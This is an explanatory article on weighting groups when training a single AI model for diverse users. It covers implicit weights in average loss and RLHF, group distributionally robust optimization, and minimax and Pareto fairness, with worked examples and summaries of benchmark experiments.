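# Training AI for many people when the weight each group deserves is uncertain

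## Why does training one model for many people require weights?

Developers usually train one machine-learning model for everyone. Its users differ in language, in what they ask about and in what they count as a good answer, and a change that improves the model for some of them often makes it worse for others. Training improves a single number, so the developer has to decide how much each group's results count toward it. A weighting is a list of these amounts, one for each group, which are non-negative and sum to one.

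Often nobody knows the right weighting, or people disagree about it. Researchers have worked on this problem in three fields: robust optimization, a set of methods for finding decisions that still work under the worst plausible conditions; fairness in machine learning; and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

### Loss, reward and the average

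A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on one example. For a model that sorts photographs of birds, the loss may be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a language model, the loss is usually larger when the model gave a lower probability to the text that actually came next. Standard training looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples.

A reward is a score that training is meant to raise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of making language models behave as people want. People first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward with its sign reversed is a loss, so most arguments about weights apply to both.

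A group is a set of people or data sources, or even a single person, whose loss or reward someone measures separately. For example, each language can be a group. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists its models' scores on a knowledge test in each language, as a percentage of the same model's English score.

Once the groups have names, the average turns out to contain a weighting. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a population as a mixture of groups, each with its own share. If L₁ is the average loss within group 1, L₂ the average loss within group 2, and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of the data, then the average over all examples is

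w₁L₁ + w₂L₂

and likewise for more groups. The developer never writes these weights down, but the training uses them all the same. A group with a small share contributes little to the sum, and so, Hashimoto and colleagues argue, it tends to end up with a higher loss.

A set of bird photographs shows how far this can go. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching. Of 4,795 training pictures only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A model could get all 56 wrong and its average error would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. When the researchers restrained a network strongly enough that it could no longer memorize the training set, average-loss training classified 97.6% of the training pictures correctly overall, and 35.7% in the group it served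 worst. (A network free to memorize got every training picture right and still did badly on new pictures from the worst group, which is a separate problem that reweighting alone does not cure.)

A developer who weights by share of the data still has to choose what to count, such as messages or people, and neither is the natural choice. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. An average over messages therefore gives an established user more weight than a newcomer, while an average over people gives them the same weight.

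RLHF involves the same choice, but less visibly. The usual training objective for the reward model adds up one term per comparison, so a group's weight is the share of comparisons its members happened to supply. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. When the disagreement is real, fitting a single reward function resolves it by a rule that nobody openly chose. In an idealized case with unlimited comparisons, that rule produces the same ranking as the Borda count, which orders answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative.

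The outcome depends on who supplies the feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected opinions on 21 language models from 1,500 people, then repeatedly let a small sample of them pick the model for everybody. Compared with representative samples of 100 people, samples of 100 white Americans appeared to pick models that suited the US population better overall, but those models left non-white participants worse off. An average over the whole population would have shown only the improvement. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four. The models are now several generations old, but the question of who chooses still applies to newer ones.

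### Four models and two groups

Suppose a developer has four candidate models and two groups of users, with the invented losses below. They can stand for error rates.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average loss at equal weights | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.335 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

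With equal weights, model A has the lowest average loss at 0.28, followed by C at 0.29 and B at 0.335. Model A serves group 1 very well but gives group 2 a wrong answer nearly half the time. A developer who instead minimizes worst-group loss, the loss of the group the model serves worst, chooses B, at 0.34. Compared with A, B lowers group 2's error rate by 12 percentage points and raises group 1's by 23. Model C ranks second by either standard.

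Models B and C both have a lower loss than model D for both groups. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. D is therefore not Pareto-optimal, but A, B and C are, since switching from any of them to another model on the list makes at least one group worse off. A developer can discard D without knowing the weights, because C has a lower weighted loss under any weights. Pareto-optimality does not determine which of A, B and C to choose.

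### Where the uncertainty comes from

The developer may not know who will use the model, because training data come from the past and the mix of users changes. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, users with typically feminine names made up 37% of those whose names could be classified in January 2024, and 52% by July 2025. By June 2026, people who mainly use a language other than English made up over half of ChatGPT's active users, with the fastest relative growth since 2023 in Africa and Asia. Even a small shift can change which model is better on average. In the table, if group 1 is 40% of users instead of 50%, A's average loss becomes 0.316 and C's becomes 0.308, so C is now the better model.

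The mix of users can also depend on the model, because people who get bad results leave. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier for two groups that started out equal in size and equally well served, with users leaving in proportion to the errors they met. By chance, one group had slightly fewer examples. Retraining on average loss then favoured the other group, which drove away more of the first group, and after 500 rounds almost none of the first group was left. A developer who saw only the final data would have concluded that this group hardly existed. Weighting people by their share of users is therefore unstable when training helps determine those shares.

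A second doubt is whether one group's loss is comparable to another's. Researchers often divide a language model's loss by the length of the text in characters, bytes (the units in which a computer stores text) or tokens (the fragments into which a model cuts it), but the same sentence has a different length in each language. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, so at an equal total loss for the same content, the loss per byte looks lower in the script that needs more bytes. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared such measures on 50 small models covering ten languages. The ranking by loss per byte followed the number of bytes almost exactly (a rank correlation of −0.94), and Chinese, which is compact, always came last. Total loss on sentences with the same meaning showed no significant link to length. Total loss therefore works well for a test set of translations,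 but it is less useful for a deployed system, where speakers of different languages ask for different things.

Changing the unit in which a group's losses are recorded has the same effect as changing the group's weight. If group 2's losses are recorded in a unit half as large, all its numbers double. Equal weights then select C, at 0.48, over B at 0.505 and A at 0.51, although no user's experience has changed. Worst-group loss has the same weakness, because halving group 2's numbers moves the selection from B to C. The spread of the numbers also matters. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) discusses a benchmark whose loss has eleven components, including rights, inequality and environmental quality. It notes that a component ranging from 0 to 1 will dominate one confined to a narrow interval, even when their weights are equal on average.

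The developer would still have to decide what each group is owed even if they knew the future users exactly and had a perfect common scale. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates two easily confused claims to priority, and a group may have either without the other. The first is fixed and comes from the purpose of the system. For example, a tutoring assistant might give extra weight to students who want guiding questions over quick answers. The second belongs to whoever is badly served at the moment, and it fades as their situation improves.

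Ding and colleagues study how to divide a limited budget of human feedback among people when AI-generated labels fill the gaps. They prove that the division with the best unweighted average can leave one group below an acceptable minimum, even when the budget is large enough to give every group its minimum. The same thing happens in the table if group 2 has a claim to an error rate of at most 0.40, because model C meets that limit but equal weights choose model A, which does not. Ding and colleagues also prove that, for their problem, if all the minimums can be met at once, there is always some weighting under which at least one of the best divisions meets them. A weighted sum can therefore work in their problem, but someone still has to specify the minimums.

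Better forecasts can reduce the first of these doubts, and better measurement can reduce some of the second, but no amount of data can settle what a group is owed. A weight of 0.6 on group 1 might reflect a forecast, a correction for units or a moral judgment, and the number alone does not show which. Two people who argue over whether the weight should be 0.6 or 0.5 may therefore be disagreeing about different things.

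### Three ways to respond

One response is to settle on a single weighting anyway, which has a respectable theoretical defence. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure a model's social value as a weighted sum of its value to each person. They appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Roughly, if society's preferences over risky prospects obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then those preferences must take the form of a weighted sum. The theorem supports using a weighted sum but does not determine the weights.

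The obvious way to get the weights is to ask people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a procedure that elicits from each stakeholder how much each feature of an outcome matters, scales every answer to the same length and takes the unweighted average. This gives the developer one objective to optimize, but it assumes that scaling puts the answers in comparable units, and the unweighted average treats all stakeholders as having an equal claim.

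The developer can also hedge by naming an admissible set, meaning all the weightings that seem reasonable, and choosing the model whose worst result over that set is least bad. The set can range from a single weighting, which leaves nothing to hedge, to every possible weighting. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) builds a set between these extremes for weights on criteria in healthcare operations decisions. Several language-model agents score the criteria, and the set includes every weighting within the range of the reported values, even combinations that no agent proposed. The same method would work for weights on groups.

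If every weighting is admissible, hedging means minimizing the worst-group loss, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term and equals that term when all the weight falls on the worst-served group. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses this objective, which selects B in the table. If the developer is confident that group 1's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the highest weighted loss over that range is 0.316 for A, 0.336 for B and 0.308 for C, so the hedged choice is C. A, B and C can therefore each be the right choice given the same table, depending only on how wide a range of weights someone considers reasonable.

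People also favour worst-group loss on moral grounds, separate from hedging. Hashimoto and colleagues connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which is to choose the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Although the formula is the same, the reason for choosing it matters once a good forecast narrows the range of possible weights. Someone who picked B because the weights were unknown should then reconsider, but someone who picked it on Rawls's grounds has no reason to, since the principle never depended on how many people belong to each group.

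Another option is to avoid guessing the weights and rank one model above another only when every admissible weighting does. This gives an incomplete ranking, called the intersection quasi-ordering. If all weightings are admissible, the table shows that B and C are each better than D, but it gives no ranking among A, B and C. A developer who has to release one of those three needs another basis for choosing.

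## How does training on the worst-off group work?

We can choose model B from a table of four by comparing the numbers in one column. In real training, the candidates are all the possible settings of a network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which are too many to list. Group DRO therefore needs an objective that a computer can optimize in small steps.

Write θ for the parameters, L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) for the average losses within m groups, and q₁, …, qₘ for a weighting. The objective is

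min over θ of [ max over q of q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ) ]

The part in brackets is a given model's loss under the weighting that makes that loss highest. Training searches for the model for which this highest loss is as low as possible.

For model A, the weighted loss is 0.10 + 0.36q₂, which reaches its maximum of 0.46 when group 2 has all the weight. When every weighting is allowed, the bracketed term always equals the largest group loss, so minimizing the objective means minimizing the worst-group loss.

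A developer could instead try to protect a model against any change in the data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can produce overly pessimistic models, which perform worse because they were trained to withstand implausible conditions. Naming groups limits the protection to changes that the developer has some reason to expect. Every training example then needs a group label, but the finished model can be used without identifying a user's group.

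### The algorithm

The obvious procedure is to find the worst-served group at each step and train only on that group. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Part of the difficulty is that the worst-group loss has a kink wherever one group overtakes another as the worst, so the direction of improvement changes abruptly there. Their own algorithm keeps a running weighting and shifts it gradually. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

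1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on the example and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on this example, scaling the adjustment by the group's new weight.

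Suppose the model is a single number θ. Group 1 wants θ to be 0 and group 2 wants it to be 1. Each group's loss is the squared distance between θ and the value it wants, so L₁ = θ² and L₂ = (1 − θ)². If group 1 supplied 90% of the data, minimizing the average loss gives θ = 0.1, with losses of 0.01 for group 1 and 0.81 for group 2. Group DRO then starts from θ = 0.1, with a step size of 1 for the group weights and 0.1 for θ.

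| | Group drawn | Its loss | Weight, group 1 | Weight, group 2 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Round 1 | 2 | 0.810 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.225 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.319 | 0.681 | 0.210 |

In round 1, group 2's weight grows from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^0.81 = 1.124, and dividing by the new total of 1.624 gives 0.692. Raising θ lowers group 2's loss at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, so θ increases by 0.1 × 0.692 × 1.8, or about 0.125. In round 2, the algorithm draws group 1. Its loss is only 0.050, so its weight rises only slightly, and θ drops by about 0.014. After one draw from each group, group 2's loss has fallen from 0.81 to 0.62 and group 1's has risen from 0.01 to 0.04.

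Group 2's weight keeps growing, on average, until θ passes 0.5. Group 1 then has the higher loss, and the weights start to move back. The model ends up swinging around θ = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. The convergence proof by Sagawa and colleagues therefore concerns the average of all the models visited during training rather than the last one. For convex losses, those whose graph curves upward like a bowl, they show that the expected gap between this average model and the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. Making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

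People sometimes decline to state their group, so the algorithm lacks some of the labels it needs. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that assigns unlabelled examples to groups in whatever way makes the worst-group loss highest, as long as each group's share of the data stays close to a known or estimated figure. If the true assignment is among those considered, the result is an upper bound on the real worst-group loss. The developer never has to guess any particular person's group, which the researchers wanted to avoid for privacy reasons.

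### A game that ends in a weighting

The algorithm simulates a game in which one player picks the model to minimize the weighted loss and an opponent picks the weighting to maximize it. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) describes a version in which the opponent always answers with the worst weighting and the model player improves through repeated play. Manoj and Patel point out that this version is slow, because the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the solution grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for minimizing an ordinary smooth convex loss. For linear regression, they found a method whose step count grows only like 1/ε^(2/3), though each step requires solving a system of linear equations.

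In the example with a single number, the opponent gains nothing by seeing the model before choosing the weights. Suppose the opponent has to commit first, to weights w₁ and w₂. The best reply is θ = w₂, which gives a weighted loss of w₁ × w₂. At the data's own shares this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The opponent's best choice is equal weights, which give 0.25, the same worst-group loss that group DRO reaches. Statisticians call such a weighting least favourable because it makes the lowest achievable loss as high as possible.

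Sagawa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the losses are continuous and convex, and the admissible set and the family of models are both convex and compact (roughly, without gaps and bounded), then the hedged model also minimises a plain weighted sum of the losses for some weighting in the admissible set. Under these conditions, hedging still selects a weighting. A developer who uses group DRO because no weights seem defensible ends up with the same model as a colleague who committed to the least favourable weights from the start. Those weights depend on how hard each group is to serve relative to the others, not on forecasts of who will use the model or arguments about what anyone is owed.

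Training on the worst-off group can give the other group no weight at all, as the four-model table shows. Group 2 has the higher loss under all four models, so the opponent gains nothing by putting weight on group 1. The least favourable weighting is therefore 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, and training chooses model B because it is the best model for group 2. Group 1's error rate could be anything up to 0.34 without affecting the choice. If the weights are restricted to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the least favourable weighting is 0.4 on group 1 and 0.6 on group 2, and model C, the hedged choice, has the lowest weighted loss. Somebody who finds zero weight on group 1 absurd, but would accept 0.4, has a reason to narrow the admissible set before training.

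The theorem doesn't cover the table, because a list of four models is not a convex family, although its conclusion holds there. It doesn't cover neural networks either, and when losses are not convex, there may be no fixed weighting that yields the hedged model. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note that most existing guarantees for this kind of training assume convexity. They prove one for a single neuron, under conditions on how the data are distributed. It guarantees only that the trained neuron's loss, at the weighting that is worst for the best possible neuron, stays within a constant factor of that best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. For larger networks, the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

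### The experiments of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification tasks, each with a misleading clue that works for most examples. In Waterbirds, the bird photographs described earlier, the clue is the background, which matches the bird 95% of the time. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Only 1,387 of them show blond men, so a network can do well by treating apparent gender as evidence of hair colour. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with words like "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence are mostly contradictions, and the first sentence implies the second in only 1,521 of them.

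Each group is a combination of correct answer and clue, such as waterbirds on land. The networks (ResNet-50 for pictures and BERT for text) are small and old by current standards. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on new examples from the group they did worst on.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect fit, average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Near-perfect fit, group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
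| Stopped early, average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Stopped early, group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Best of a wider search, average loss | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Best of a wider search, group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

When the networks trained until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. It helped by 17 points on Waterbirds, even though the networks trained with and without it both classified every training picture correctly. The path of training evidently affected which of the many perfect fits the network reached on that task.

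With early stopping, the image networks made one pass through the data instead of 50 or 300, and the text network made three instead of 20. With this shorter training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 79 points on Waterbirds, 63 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

The first two gains somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because early stopping had made the average-loss networks much worse for their worst group. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since the researchers searched over training settings for both methods and kept the settings that did best on separate validation data. There, the gains are 28, 41 and 11 points, while average accuracy falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

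The loss is also small because of the tasks. The groups agree about which bird is in a picture, and a network that recognizes the bird by its shape is right on either background. One model can therefore serve every group well, and group DRO mainly steers training toward it. When people want different answers from a language model, a gain for one group may directly worsen another's results, as it does between models A and B. So these experiments are weak evidence about how much hedging would lose when the groups' interests really conflict.

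### Why regularization decides the result

Weights only matter when lowering one group's training loss raises another's. If a network can bring every group's training loss to zero, the weighted sum is zero under any weighting, and the average-loss and worst-group objectives have the same solutions. The network's poor results for the smallest group then come from a failure to generalize. It has memorized the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning much that applies to new ones.

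Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One technique is early stopping, and another is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages the elaborate settings that memorizing requires. Sagawa and colleagues raised this penalty to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual strength on the image tasks. The networks could then no longer fit every training example, and the training objective determined which ones they got wrong. On Waterbirds, average-loss training produced the 35.7% training accuracy on the rare group mentioned earlier, while group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst training group. On new pictures, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for average-loss training, and its average accuracy was slightly higher too. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, not the stronger penalty.

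Sagawa and colleagues say that trade-offs between losses occur naturally in generative models, which predict text or images instead of sorting them. Such a model's loss doesn't reach zero, because a sentence can continue in many ways. Weights should therefore affect training without special measures, and Cao and colleagues cite work that improved large language models by changing the weights of data sources during training. Fine-tuning a big network on a small set of labelled answers looks more like the bird photographs, so a developer who applies group DRO there should check that the training loss hasn't gone to zero for every group.

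Restraint still leaves a larger gap between training and test results for some groups than for others. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's training loss before identifying the worst group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, a group of 100 examples gets an extra 0.2 and a group of 10,000 gets 0.02. The small group then counts as the worst even when its training loss is somewhat lower than the large group's.

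The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.9 points. It would do nothing in average-loss training, because it would add the same constant to every model's score. A developer can also set C too high. At C = 4, small groups in Waterbirds did better but large ones did worse. Choosing C is therefore another judgment about how much a group should count, although C is introduced as a statistical correction.

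### Do simpler methods work as well?

If the problem is that some groups are rare, a developer could give every group the same fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by drawing examples from each group equally often. This method came fairly close to group DRO on the image tasks, scoring 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, below even average-loss training, and the equal weights seem to have overemphasized the rare group.

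Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a more demanding test in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They added a fourth task, CivilComments, where a network must recognize toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a race. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and repeated each one five times. Besides equal weights, they tested subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

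| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal weights | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best mean only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three tasks, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference within the noise. Average-loss training also looks far better than it did in 2019. It trails group DRO by 1.6 points on Waterbirds instead of 28, probably because the later search covered more settings, including the learning rate and the number of examples per step.

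Subsampling was faster than group DRO, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. It also depended less on regularization, losing 1.5 points when the researchers removed most of it, while group DRO lost about 10. In Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures, and it still had the highest score. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the rest of the data.

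They also conjecture that the misleading clue in MultiNLI is mild, because negation words appear in only a small part of the data, and that the network has to learn much else. Balancing the groups exactly would then go too far, because it throws away or neglects data that the network needs, while group DRO shifts weight only as far as the losses require. This fits the theory, since equal weights are just a guess at the least favourable weighting and may not be close to it.

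For all of these methods, the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose among the trained networks. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 points for average-loss training. Both drops are about twice the 7-point difference between the two objectives. A developer with few group labels may do best to use them to measure each group's results before deciding which model to release.

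Another rival method trains the whole network on average loss as usual, then refits only the last layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the paper behind this method, argues that ordinary training already learns the useful features and that the last layer merely relies too much on the misleading ones. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading features.

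Later work found that refitting the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when the refitting data were not balanced by group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varying the ratio of rare to common groups separately in each stage of training. Refitting tended to help only when the second set of data was better balanced than the first. Successful variants that seemed not to need group labels shifted the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong. Much of the benefit therefore comes from better balance, whether a method achieves it directly or indirectly. MultiNLI was again an exception, because worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and the best mix had more examples from the common groups than from the rare ones.

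*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually did better than last-layer retraining, probably because it can change the whole network and learn from all the data. But it improved results less than two correction methods that are more specialized. On one artificial data set, group DRO raised accuracy on the rare groups from near zero to about 50% and lowered it on the common groups.

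*BiasFlow* (2026) raises a different doubt, about what the network's earlier layers have learned. With new final layers, a network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 40.7%, compared with 64.1% for one that also had a penalty on its earlier layers. The original network's good worst-group results may therefore depend partly on its last layer, which matters if a developer wants to reuse the network for something else.

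Some newer methods weight individual examples instead of groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses group labels only in the validation data and weights each training example by how well it matches a reference set. Pictures whose backgrounds fall between land and water keep fairly high weights even when they belong to a common group. In the paper's own tests, the method equals or beats several others that had a group label for every training example. If independent tests confirm this, the main practical objection to worst-group training, the cost of labelling everyone, becomes weaker. Someone still has to decide which groups to label in the validation data.

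## What does minimax fairness give the worst-off group, and what does it cost the others?

Group DRO aims for what fairness researchers call minimax fairness, which means choosing the model with the lowest worst-group loss. The main alternative is to require the same error rate for every group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that people who ask for equal error rates often hope the disadvantaged group's errors will fall. But a developer can also close the gap by making the model worse for the group it served well.

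In the four-model table, the gap between the two groups' losses is 0.36 for A, 0.01 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.06 for D. A developer who ranks models by this gap would choose B, as would one who uses minimax, but would place D above C even though C has a lower loss for both groups. If the table also had a model E with a loss of 0.36 for each group, the developer ranking by gap would choose E, while the one using minimax would still choose B, which has a lower loss for both groups.

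### Why equal losses never beat minimax

This holds in many cases beyond those in the table. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) define the minimax Pareto-fair model as the Pareto-optimal model with the lowest worst-group loss. They prove that if a classifier in the available class gives every group the same loss, no group has a lower loss under it than under the minimax Pareto-fair model.

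If the equal-loss classifier gives every group a loss of e, its worst-group loss is also e. The minimax model minimizes worst-group loss, so none of its groups has a loss above e.

A developer who must equalize losses across groups can start from the minimax model and raise the better-served groups' losses until they match the worst-off group's. Every group still does at least as well as it would under any equal-loss classifier in the same model class. Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between the minimax model and the equalized one to policymakers. If a Pareto-optimal model has equal losses, it is already minimax, so the two goals don't conflict.

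The gap between groups' losses often doesn't disappear, because some groups are harder to predict than others. Martinez and colleagues work this out for the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each group's loss is a floor plus an extra amount. The floor is the loss that the best predictor for that group alone would still have, and the weights affect only the extra amount.

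Suppose a certain kind of patient is equally common in two groups, but the chance of recovery is 0.2 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, and the model can't see the group. With equal weights, the best prediction is 0.4. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, it is 0.5, which is closer to group 2's actual chance and further from group 1's. If the chances were the same in both groups for every kind of patient, the same predictions would be best for both, and each group would get the lowest loss the model's inputs allow. Those lowest losses could still differ between the groups, and then the only ways to make them equal would be to give the model better inputs or deliberately make its predictions worse for one group.

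### What plain minimax overlooks

Without the Pareto requirement, minimax can select a model even when another is better for one group and no worse for the other. Suppose a model F had losses of 0.20 for group 1 and 0.34 for group 2. Plain minimax treats B and F as tied, although B's error rate is 13 points higher for group 1 and the same for group 2. The Pareto requirement rules B out. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, note the same defect in a related rule that maximizes the smallest proportional gain. With more than two groups, that rule can select an option even when another is better for some groups and worse for none.

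With three groups, the Pareto requirement may not settle the matter either. Consider two models with these invented losses:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.267 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.283 |

G and H both have a worst-group loss of 0.40, and neither is better for everyone. *Minimax Group Fairness* breaks such ties by the lowest overall error, which selects G if the groups are equally large. A few months later, in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) extended protection beyond the worst-off group. Their lexicographic rule first minimizes the highest loss, then the second-highest among the models that tie, and so on, which selects H. A model selected by this rule is always Pareto-optimal, because any model that lowered one group's loss without raising another's would have ranked higher.

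The rule can be very sensitive to small measurement errors. In an example close to one in the 2021 paper, a developer can use either of two models or choose between them at random for each user. The first has error rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three groups, and the second has 0.502, 0 and 0.5. The exact rule selects the first model, which makes no errors on group 3. Suppose sampling noise leads the developer to accept a worst error of 0.501. An even mixture of the two models then qualifies, with errors of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25. The rule selects the mixture because it halves the second-highest error, and group 3's error rises from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that allows for such measurement errors. They prove that a model that meets this version on a large enough sample of every group also approximately meets it in the population.

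### What the experiments measured

The 2020 experiments used small models and mostly small data sets, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what each side gained and lost. The largest contrast comes from Martinez and colleagues, who predicted from clinical notes whether intensive-care patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome, and included outcome because ordinary training did badly on the patients who died. The table gives accuracy in percent.

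| | All patients | Mean of the groups | Worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto-fair | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| The same, then equalized | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Minimax training raised accuracy in the worst group by 54 points and lowered overall accuracy by 13. Equal sampling could provide most of that gain. Going from equal sampling to minimax training added the last 6 points for the worst group and lowered overall accuracy by another 3. In the bottom row, a correction after training narrowed the largest gap by about 6 points, but it did not help the worst group and it lowered the average over groups by 6 points. This is roughly what the theorem would lead us to expect.

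On 10,000 images of skin lesions, with the seven diagnoses as groups, the worst group's Brier score (lower is better) was 1.38 with average-loss training, 0.64 with equal sampling and 0.56 with minimax training. The average score over all images worsened in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.41 to 0.49. Switching from equal sampling to minimax training therefore improved the worst group's score by 0.08 and worsened the average by 0.08, though the scores varied too much between splits of the data for either figure to be precise. On a census data set for predicting income, all the methods performed about the same.

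Diana and colleagues compared minimax with an algorithm that equalizes errors across groups. In 8,760 hours of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, the only difference was that equalizing errors raised those for winter and autumn to the level of the worst season. On COMPAS, a data set of arrests in a Florida county, they predicted whether people would reoffend within two years and protected groups by race and by sex at once. Group errors ran from about 0.295 to 0.325 under the minimax model and from 0.38 to 0.39 under the equal-error model, so every group, including the worst-off, had a higher error when errors were equalized. These results are from the training data.

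Minimax also had a drawback. In their data on violent crime in American communities, the error for communities where white residents were the largest group nearly quadrupled, from 0.005 to a little below the minimax value of just under 0.02.

More recent evidence is less favourable to both approaches. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared tuned versions of average-loss training and a range of other methods on seven image data sets, with two groups in each comparison. Group DRO had a better worst-group score than average-loss training on only two of the seven. On the other five, group DRO and a method that penalizes the gap between groups each left both groups worse off than average-loss training did. RandAugment, which alters the training images at random, improved both groups' results on all seven.

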